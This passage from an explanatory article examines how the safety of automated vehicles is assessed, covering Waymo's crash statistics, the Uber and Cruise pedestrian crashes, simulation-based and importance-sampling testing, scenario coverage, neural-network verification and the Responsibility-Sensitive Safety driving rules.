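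Waymo replies that it approves each release through a separate safety process and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works. A long run of safe releases is some evidence that the next one will be safe. But a serious new fault could get through the same process, and it would appear in the crash record only after people had been hurt.

Koopman also objects to how companies describe the people who help the cars. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman mention remote operators, police officers who have had to move stuck robotaxis, and a power cut that stranded cars across a city when too few remote staff were available. Waymo answers that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice.

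The crash rates remain valid for the whole service, including its staff, but they cannot show how safe the software would be with less help from them. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more remote assistants, its old crash rate might no longer apply, even if the software stayed the same.

### Empty cars and risks to other people

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so there are fewer people for a crash to injure. Teoh and colleagues analysed 64 Waymo crashes, and the Waymo was empty in 31 of them. Of those 31 crashes, 19% caused a confirmed or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes in which the Waymo was occupied.

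If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 possible injury crashes instead of 21. By this rough calculation, the reduction compared with human drivers would be about 66% instead of 75%, so empty cars explain some of Waymo's advantage but not most of it.

Waymo makes a similar argument from airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same drop as for injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury can benefit the public, provided empty robotaxis don't add too much traffic.

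Koopman also worries that robotaxis could make travel safer for their passengers while shifting risk to others. He imagines self-driving cars cutting annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but with every victim a child hit on a school crossing by a car running a red light. The public would still be right to object, despite the large fall in deaths.

Waymo's figures so far show no such shift. Its injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, with cyclists by 86% and with motorcyclists by 82%. Teoh and colleagues, who had data from far fewer miles, found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human rate, but the estimate is based on three crashes and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

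A robotaxi can also endanger others without touching them. If it brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi may drive on undamaged. Waymo says its comparison includes crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo. But the comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo may have contributed, because police records leave out such vehicles too. This keeps the comparison fair, but it omits some of the harm that worries Koopman. It also leaves out harm to patients when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

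A crash rate measures one company's results in the places where it drives, and gives little information about why the crashes happened. Investigators can often find the cause of a single crash in the car's records, but one crash cannot show how often the same mistake happens.

### How Uber's test car lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 m away. Its laser scanner then gave the software a series of different answers about what she was:

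| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Other | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

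Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a new, stationary object. Once a label had lasted long enough, the software predicted a path typical of that kind of object, such as a bicycle following its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

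She was walking steadily across the road. A much simpler program that ignored labels and extended her recorded path in a straight line might have predicted the danger several seconds earlier. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 m away and could have stopped in about 28 m by braking at 7 m/s².

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. During this second the system was supposed to check the danger, or the human supervisor could take over. By then a collision was unavoidable, and the system was designed to respond by slowing the car gradually and sounding a warning, not by braking fully. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the danger would not have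 stopped the car in time, but would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering. The supervisor was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

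Needless braking is a hazard, but Uber's designers relied on a person to respond during the one-second delay in braking, and people are poor at watching a system that rarely fails. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

### How Cruise's car misread a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing a street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

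Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had tracked the woman only intermittently after the first collision. When the Cruise car hit her, the software wrongly classified the impact as a minor collision with the car's side. It was programmed to pull over out of the traffic after such a collision, so the car moved off. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the left side, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. The car stopped again only when her body made one of its wheels move unusually, which the software classified as a mechanical fault.

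Moving to the roadside is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here pulling over was far more dangerous than staying still, but the car could not account for that because it had lost track of where the pedestrian was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of collision had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

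A human driver caused the first collision. A crash-rate study would record the whole event as one injury crash, without separating the injuries the woman had already suffered from those the Cruise car added by moving. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Teoh and colleagues count this crash and Uber's as enough to end the companies' programmes.

### School buses and school zones

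US drivers must normally stop when a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could make them slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past while its lights were still flashing. By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 cases that school year, and said that five of them had happened in November, after Waymo had released a software update meant to fix the problem.

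None of these cars hit a child, so the errors don't appear in Waymo's injury rates. Nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars met, so we also can't compare Waymo with human drivers, who pass school buses illegally too. But the cars repeatedly made the same error in a situation where one failure could be fatal. Yoshida and Koopman ask why promised fixes haven't prevented more incidents of the same kind.

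An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 Waymo cars whose software could cause them to hit chains, gates and similar barriers that human drivers usually see easily. The collisions caused no injuries. A low overall crash rate had not ruled out this specific weakness in perception and planning.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before contact. The car may well have reacted faster than most people would have. But its speed before the child appeared also mattered, because with the same braking, a car starting at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child.

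Koopman says an average crash rate can hide patterns such as a car's failure to drive more cautiously near schools and playgrounds. A car with good dynamic risk assessment should slow down there because a child might run out, even before its sensors detect one. To check this, engineers would need to examine thousands of drives past schools, nearly all of which end without a crash.

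## Can simulated scenarios stand in for road miles?

In a simulator, engineers can send a car past a school ten thousand times, have a child run out each time, and repeat the test after every software update. Nobody gets hurt, and the engineers don't have to wait for a rare event to happen. But they have to choose which situations to simulate and estimate how often each one happens on real roads, and they can't use the simulator to check whether they are right.

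### From a sentence to a test run

Scenario-based testing begins with a functional scenario, which is a situation described in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by choosing the quantities that matter and giving each a range. They then pick one value from each range to get a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a driving test that an independent organisation could give to any automated vehicle. They describe a cut-in with only two quantities, the gap and the speed difference at the moment the other car starts to move over. In one concrete run, the gap might be 10 m and the tested car might be travelling 8 m/s faster. If the other car keeps a constant speed, the least braking that avoids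 a collision is:

closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) = 8² ÷ 20 = 3.2 m/s²

This is firm braking, but well within a car's ability. With a gap of 5 m and a speed difference of 10 m/s, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s² even if it reacted instantly, and that is about the limit of its tyres on a dry road.

Recorded traffic shows which scenario values are realistic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset. They left out cut-ins that need almost no response and those that demand harder braking than any recorded driver managed. They chose 36 cases from the rest, taking more from the dangerous ones. The car drives each case three times because a learned system may respond differently each time, and it fails if any run ends in a collision.

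Crash records and expert analysis supply situations that are rare in ordinary traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), for example, uses real crashes to guide how simulated road users behave. But crash records mostly describe human drivers' mistakes, and an ADS may make different ones. Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded, but only if they think of them. The full test by Liu and colleagues covers 14 driving skills, which correspond to crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the county they studied.

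Avoiding a collision is the simplest pass criterion, but a car can meet it by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. Liu and colleagues therefore also rate how cautiously the car behaves. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, which passed six of the 14 skills. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
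| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 79% |

Autoware passed the cut-in test, but it overreacted in 81% of the runs.

Liu and colleagues designed the cut-in test so that a pass would give 95% confidence that the car has the skill. Yet even if the 108 runs were independent random samples of real cut-ins, completing them all without a crash would show only, with that confidence, that the car crashes in fewer than 2.8% of real cut-ins. The stronger conclusion relies on the assumption that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones. This assumption is reasonable for a simple braking formula but doubtful for a neural network, whose response may change sharply when its input changes slightly.

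### Finding rare crashes

*TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, explains that passes and failures on predefined scenarios cannot provide a crash rate because the mix of scenarios doesn't match real traffic. The most direct way to estimate the rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and wait for crashes, but this takes a very long time because crashes are rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any given moment of driving between one in a billion and one in a million.

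Suppose that a car has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of crashing in each simulated trip. When crashes are this rare, the typical error of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of them the simulation produces:

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(number of crashes)

Estimating the crash rate with a 10% error requires about 100 simulated crashes, which takes about 100 million trips. If each trip takes 10 seconds to simulate, one computer would need 32 years and a thousand computers would need 12 days.

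Adaptive search finds crashes much faster by using the result of each run to choose the next. If a cut-in at 20 m leaves the car 6 m to spare and one at 15 m leaves 2 m, the next run uses 13 m. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts such a search from real crashes. A search can also control several vehicles at once. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make the eight vehicles nearest the tested car cause a crash. In one result, three vehicles surrounded it and left it nowhere to go.

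Engineers can learn from a crash found by searching simulated scenarios, but they can't tell from it how often anything similar would happen on the road, or whether any driver could have avoided it. The search may also keep finding the same weakness and miss others.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each run has a weight:

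weight = probability of the run in real traffic ÷ its probability in the test

The estimated crash probability is the sum of the weights of all runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose that engineers make crashes 1,000 times likelier, and that every crash has the same weight of 1/1,000. The probability of a crash per run rises to one in 1,000, so about 100,000 (10⁵) runs produce the 100 crashes they need. The estimate is still correct:

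100 × (1/1,000) ÷ 100,000 = 10⁻⁶

In practice the weights differ, which makes the method less efficient. If 99 crashes each have a weight of 0.0005 and one has a weight of 0.05, that single crash accounts for about half the estimate. If the test never produces some type of crash that occurs in real traffic, the estimate leaves it out.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

To calculate the weights, engineers also need to know how often events happen in real traffic. For example, they might believe that a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and find that the car crashes in 1% of simulated cut-ins. The estimated probability of such a crash is then 10⁻⁶ per trip. If dangerous cut-ins are really three times as common, the true probability is 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the simulation will still give 10⁻⁶ because every weight is based on the wrong frequency. Ten times as many runs would shrink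 the stated error from 10% to about 3%, but the estimate would still be a third of the true value.

Such an error can even change which version of the software looks safer. As *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) explains, a crash rate adds up the crash risk in each scenario, weighted by how often that scenario occurs. Suppose that dangerous cut-ins and sudden stops ahead each happen 100 times per million miles. Version A crashes in 1% of the cut-ins and 3% of the stops, while version B crashes in 2% of the cut-ins and 1% of the stops. A has four crashes per million miles and B has three. If cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, A has six and B has seven.

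The paper proposes measuring what share of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, regardless of how often each scenario occurs. This avoids the problem, but it counts a situation that a car meets once a century as much as one it meets every day.

### Training traffic to test the car

Besides the search for crashes, Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper in *Nature* included a way to use machine learning for importance sampling. Most vehicles in their simulation drive as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, the software picks out the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the tested car, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Most moments of driving are uneventful and useless for training the network, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In their basic experiment on a simulated two-lane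 highway, this discarded 99.78% of the time steps.

The car crashed in about one in 6.3 million runs with ordinary simulated traffic and one in 300 with the trained traffic, so the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent. Feng and colleagues wanted a 90% confidence interval that extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes if they all carry equal weight. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs for this, while simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes in the trained traffic carried unequal weights, which raised the number of runs needed about tenfold, from about 9,400.

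The researchers also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. The tests took 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With ordinary simulated traffic, they would have taken more than 20 million runs on each.

Feng and colleagues showed that their method gives the same crash rate as a much longer run of ordinary simulated traffic, but they did not show that either rate matches the rate on real roads. For example, they varied the traffic and the road layout but not the weather. The other vehicles on the tracks were also virtual, so the experiment could not show whether the car's sensors would have detected real ones.

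In 2026, Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the *Nature* paper, used the approach to test the driving software Autoware in a simulated urban area with junctions and roundabouts. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The researchers also found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the problem.

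Finding that fault was useful, but a car that crashes this often hardly needs importance sampling, since about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have produced 100 crashes. The method would save far more simulation on a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver does. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because researchers can easily obtain it, and they acknowledge that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

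### When the car changes the scene

The easiest way to simulate a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, is to replay a recording of one. Replay works well for checking whether new software detects the other car in the recorded camera images, but it stops working when the new software drives differently from the car that made the recording.

Suppose the other driver pulled in 15 m ahead of the recording car. If the new software drives 2 m/s faster, after 8 seconds it has gained 16 m and is level with the back of the other car. In the replay, that car pulls in anyway and the two collide, whereas a real driver would probably have waited. A replay can also miss dangers. If the new software leaves a gap of 45 m instead of 20 m, more drivers will cut in, but the recording contains only the cut-ins that happened.

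In a closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to the tested car, so engineers have to model how people respond. Many tests simplify these responses. In the cut-in test by Liu and colleagues, the other car ignores the tested car once it begins its own lane change, which makes the manoeuvre easier to perform on a real track.

Some newer simulators use a learned model to generate the surroundings as the car drives. *WM-Cov* (2026) points out that the same planned scenario can then develop differently for each driving system. It therefore uses the completed runs, rather than the list of planned scenarios, to assess what the tests cover.

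Frequencies measured on human drivers may also not apply to a car that adjusts its following distance to its own risk estimate, because that distance affects how often other drivers cut in. A threefold error is therefore quite possible even with excellent traffic data.

### Checking the simulator against the road

One way to check a simulator is to simulate human drivers and compare their crashes with official records. Liu and colleagues obtained 2.93 crashes per million miles in their simulator, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated drivers crash when they fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the method adjusts how often they do so until the frequency of each type of crash is close to the recorded one. A better check would be to predict something not used in the adjustment, such as the crash rate in another city. The researchers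 also had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation.

Whether a simulator is accurate enough also depends on its purpose. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine specialists from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. Several said that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning but not perception. A simulation may show whether a car brakes in time when another cuts in front of it, but reveal little about whether its camera would detect the other car in low sun, because light and reflections are hard to reproduce. Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues note in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) that even subtle differences between simulation and the road in sensor noise, weather and traffic behaviour can make a model perform worse on the road.

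The software tested in simulation may also differ from the software in the vehicle. One of the specialists told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. Companies therefore combine pure simulation with tests on the real computer, in a complete vehicle, on a track and on public roads.

Engineers can check a simulated failure more easily than a simulated pass. If the car crashes in a simulated cut-in, they can stage the same cut-in on a track and see whether it crashes there too. They can restage only a few of the cut-ins when the car has passed a million. Even a crude simulator can therefore be good at finding faults while providing little evidence that none remain.

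### Measuring what the tests cover

Coverage measures how much of a set of situations the tests include. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, of situations and of requirements. For the cut-in, engineers could divide the gap and the speed difference into ten ranges each and count how many of the 100 combinations they have tested. Even if they tested all 100, they would not know how the self-driving car responds when a car with a swaying trailer cuts in, because the combinations vary only the gap and the speed difference.

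Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, look for gaps by comparing simulated traffic with recorded traffic. They turn each scene into a graph, in which points represent road users and lines show who is ahead, alongside or oncoming. In a cut-in, for instance, the line between two cars changes from "alongside" to "ahead". They defined 18 common patterns by hand, including cut-ins, and searched for them in 17,000 recorded scenes and 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62% of the road users overall, and some were much rarer in the simulator:

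| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| The vehicle ahead leaves the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Mühlenstädt and Bause generated the simulated traffic with a script they wrote themselves, so a better script could fill these gaps, and the comparison shows engineers what to add. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that patterns don't have to be defined by hand. But both methods find only situations that are in the recordings and missing from the simulator, so they can't reveal a situation that is missing from both.

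The problem is no easier for end-to-end driving. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with practitioners, includes only one study on how to make tests of such systems complete. That study collects real examples of a manoeuvre, learns which values tend to occur together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered the study highly relevant, but the review found it still unclear what level of coverage they should aim for.

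### Edge cases written by AI agents

Language models can suggest situations that engineers have not listed. In Hodge and colleagues' framework, one model writes scenarios and another criticises them. After a simulator runs the revised versions, the program requests similar scenarios if the tested system did badly and different ones if it did well. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a room with stationary obstacles, a much simpler task than driving in traffic.

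Hodge and colleagues compared 512 scenarios from the agents with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran every scenario 50 times. The robot completed about 80% of the random runs. It completed fewer of the agents' runs and had more collisions in them. But the agents usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random generators often chose fewer, so some of the extra failures may have come from crowding rather than from well-designed scenarios. A random generator that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison.

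The agents also tended to place obstacles in the same eight directions from the centre and in patterns such as lines and circles, so they covered less of the room than the random generators did. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the agents to supplement random generation and acknowledge that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage.

### Can field monitoring complete the list?

The specialists interviewed by Song and colleagues reported no established way to tell when a set of scenarios is complete enough. In practice, developers add failures and unfamiliar situations to the tests as vehicles record them on the road. The set doesn't have to be complete at the start if this process steadily turns what ISO 21448 calls unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones.

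How well this works depends on how many kinds of danger are missing from the list. Imagine two fleets that each meet an unlisted danger once every million miles:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of unlisted danger | 10 | 1,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 10 million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Kinds found after 100 million miles | 10 | 95 |
| Unlisted dangers still to come, per million miles | Almost none | 0.9 |

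If developers fix every problem that monitoring finds, they remove nearly all of the danger in fleet A, but 95 fixes remove less than a tenth of the danger in fleet B.

Developers can tell which fleet theirs resembles by checking whether the surprises repeat. In its second 50 million miles, each fleet meets about 50 of these dangers. Fleet A has met nearly all of them before, whereas about 46 of fleet B's are new. Field data can therefore provide evidence of how incomplete the list is, which a coverage measure based on the list alone cannot. The result still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the car with the swaying trailer is a new kind of danger or another cut-in.

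Monitoring can also miss events that the car's software misinterprets, as happened when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian. Finding a problem doesn't guarantee a fix either, as Waymo's repeated errors with school buses showed.

Even if monitoring works perfectly, much of its evidence comes after release. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would take eight months to drive 100 million miles. If it resembled fleet B, it would encounter about 100 dangers in that time, nearly all of a kind that nobody had tested.

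## Can anything be proved about a learned driver?

Engineers can simulate a million foggy drives and still miss a density of fog in which the car steers out of its lane. A mathematical proof can cover every density in a range. Researchers have proved limits on how much a neural network's steering can change when its camera images change. They have also proved that a car obeying certain distance rules won't cause particular kinds of crash, whatever software is driving, but they haven't proved that a car will notice a child in the road.

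### Bounding a tiny network by hand

To prove something about a network, engineers first state a property, which is a set of inputs and a condition the output must meet for all of them. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or to find a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output fails the condition.

Take a toy network whose only input is the strength of the fog, x, from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense). Its output is the number of degrees by which the fog changes the steering. It has two artificial neurons of a common type called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

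a = ReLU(4x − 1)

b = ReLU(4x − 2)

steering change = a − b

Suppose engineers want to prove that the change never exceeds 2 degrees in either direction. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the whole range of inputs through the network one step at a time. As x goes from 0 to 1, 4x − 1 goes from −1 to 3, so a lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, b lies between 0 and 2. The steering change therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3 degrees, and the proof fails because 3 is over the limit.

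Yet the network does meet the limit, since its steering never changes by more than 1 degree. The change could reach 3 degrees only if a were 3 while b was 0, but a is 3 only in the densest fog, and b is then 2. Interval bounds ignore this connection, which can make the range too wide but never too narrow. A successful proof is therefore reliable, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the network is unsafe.

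One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. When x is between 0.75 and 1, a lies between 2 and 3 and b between 1 and 2, so the change is between 0 and 2 degrees. The change also stays within the limit in the other three quarters of the range, which completes the proof.

Another remedy, called linear bound propagation, is to track how each neuron depends on x. Over the whole range, a is never above the line 3x, and b is never below the line 3x − 1.5. The change therefore cannot exceed 3x − (3x − 1.5) = 1.5 degrees.

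| Method | Range of steering change |
|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1° |
| Intervals, all inputs at once | −2 to 3° |
| Intervals, two halves | −1 to 3° |
| Intervals, four quarters | 0 to 2° |
| Lines, all inputs at once | −0.5 to 1.5° |

### Why larger networks are harder

Each layer of a network starts from the previous layer's overestimated ranges and widens them further. After many layers, the computed range may be too wide to be useful.

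Exact methods avoid this by considering whether each ReLU is on (passing a positive number) or off (giving zero). For any one combination of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. The toy network has at most four combinations, but 50 ReLUs that could each be on or off would have more than 10¹⁵, and networks for driving have thousands of ReLUs.

Modern verifiers therefore combine bounds with splitting. They compute a quick bound, set aside every case it proves, and split only the rest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools all work this way and run on graphics processors. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, either by proof or by counterexample. Its results varied greatly between networks:

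| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Size is only part of the difficulty, because a small enough change to an image leaves most ReLUs firmly on or off, even in a huge network. The traffic-sign results are more worrying for self-driving cars. Two of the three classifiers recognised over 95% of the German signs in their test set, but the verifier usually found a slightly altered image that changed the answer.

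Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes with 83.5% accuracy. The verifier could guarantee a correct answer for 66.0% of the photographs when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the guaranteed share fell to 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the photographs, compared with 6.6% for the smaller network. When the pixels could change four times as much, the guaranteed share was about 35%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs was below 58%.

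Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds numbers. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

### Steering in fog that nobody simulated

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to end-to-end steering in the CARLA simulator. They trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban main road. In each pair, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, night and low sun. The networks steer using a single front camera's images while a conventional controller holds the speed at 20 mph. They have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and the team kept them small because larger networks take longer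 to verify.

For many positions along each road, the simulator produced a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same viewpoint. Ghalan and colleagues then blended the two:

image = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image)

As s goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from clear to foggy. Thousands of pixel values now depend on a single number, as in the toy network, so the verifier can split the range of s into 16 pieces and bound each one. The team treated night and low sun in the same way.

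Ghalan and colleagues next decided how much steering error is acceptable. The car has 0.67 m to spare on each side of its lane, which a steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up in 1.85 seconds at 20 mph. They certify a case if the change in steering, averaged over the whole lap, cannot exceed 0.84 degrees for any choice of s at each position. The main road has 133 positions, so testing just ten strengths at each would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The certification calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving one case in the simulator.

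Leaving out clear conditions, where there is nothing to prove, the study had 12 cases:

| | Stayed in lane in the simulator | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | 2 | 5 |

No network that left its lane received a certificate, which is encouraging. But four of the five certificates were for the highway, and the team had chosen the 1.85-second figure by looking at when cars left their lane on the highway. The verdicts did stay the same across a fairly wide range of values. On the main road, where the team used the same figure, they could certify only one case in six.

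The proof revealed possible dangers that tests at full strength would miss. On the main road, low sun at full strength changed the average steering of the network trained in clear conditions by only 37% of the limit, but at 60% strength the change was 187%. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in low sun, but those laps were at full strength, where the average change was well within the limit. This suggests that the average misses some dangerous errors, because a drift to the left on one long bend can cancel out a drift to the right on the next.

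The certificate also covers only the change from clear conditions, not the errors a network already makes in them. The better-trained network on the main road was up to 0.40 m off centre in clear conditions, so additional drift that the certificate allows could take it out of the lane. In low sun this network had a certificate and drifted 0.67 m, which left no margin.

A network may not respond to a blend of a clear and a foggy image as it would to thin fog. The team first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images matched the simulator's fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's fog. Its response to real fog could be different again. The study did not cover other road users, junctions or decisions about braking. It also left out rain, because CARLA's rain varies randomly from image to image.

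Current end-to-end planners are much more complex. Many use several cameras and plan a whole path among other vehicles. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public research in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and found that the evidence for these planners' safety is still mostly benchmark scores, and that formal verification of them is far less developed than benchmarking. Some benchmarks measure how closely a planned path matches one that a human drove, and a planner can score well on these yet be unable to recover from its own small mistakes. Companies may have better evidence that they haven't published.

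### Proving the rules of driving

Engineers can also prove that certain driving rules prevent crashes, without analysing the network. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that Wolf's stopped-truck example challenged. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

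For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind may still be accelerating, and takes some time to respond before it brakes. The smallest safe gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind accelerates at no more than a during the response time ρ. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

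Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 m to stop, while the car in front needs 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the car behind can brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 40.3 m and the safe gap to about 36 m.

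The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes uses induction, which means showing that a car that is safe now will also be safe at the next stage. While the gap is larger than d, the cars cannot be touching. When the gap shrinks to d, the car behind must respond as the formula assumes, which leaves it just enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes at B. It keeps responding this way until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how researchers checked this part of RSS with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

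The argument holds no matter how a learned planner chooses the car's speed while the gap is safe, provided that the car brakes when the rule requires it.

### What RSS guarantees

RSS guarantees that a car won't cause a crash, as RSS defines blame, if its perception is correct and the assumptions behind the formula hold. The car can still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent another driver from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if every road user obeyed the rules and assumptions, there would be no crashes.

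Even a correct proof can mislead someone who overlooks an assumption. The 2017 proof assumes that the car behind brakes less hard than the car in front. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that if the car behind brakes harder, it can hit the car in front before either has stopped. The formula doesn't rule out this collision because it compares only where the two cars stop.

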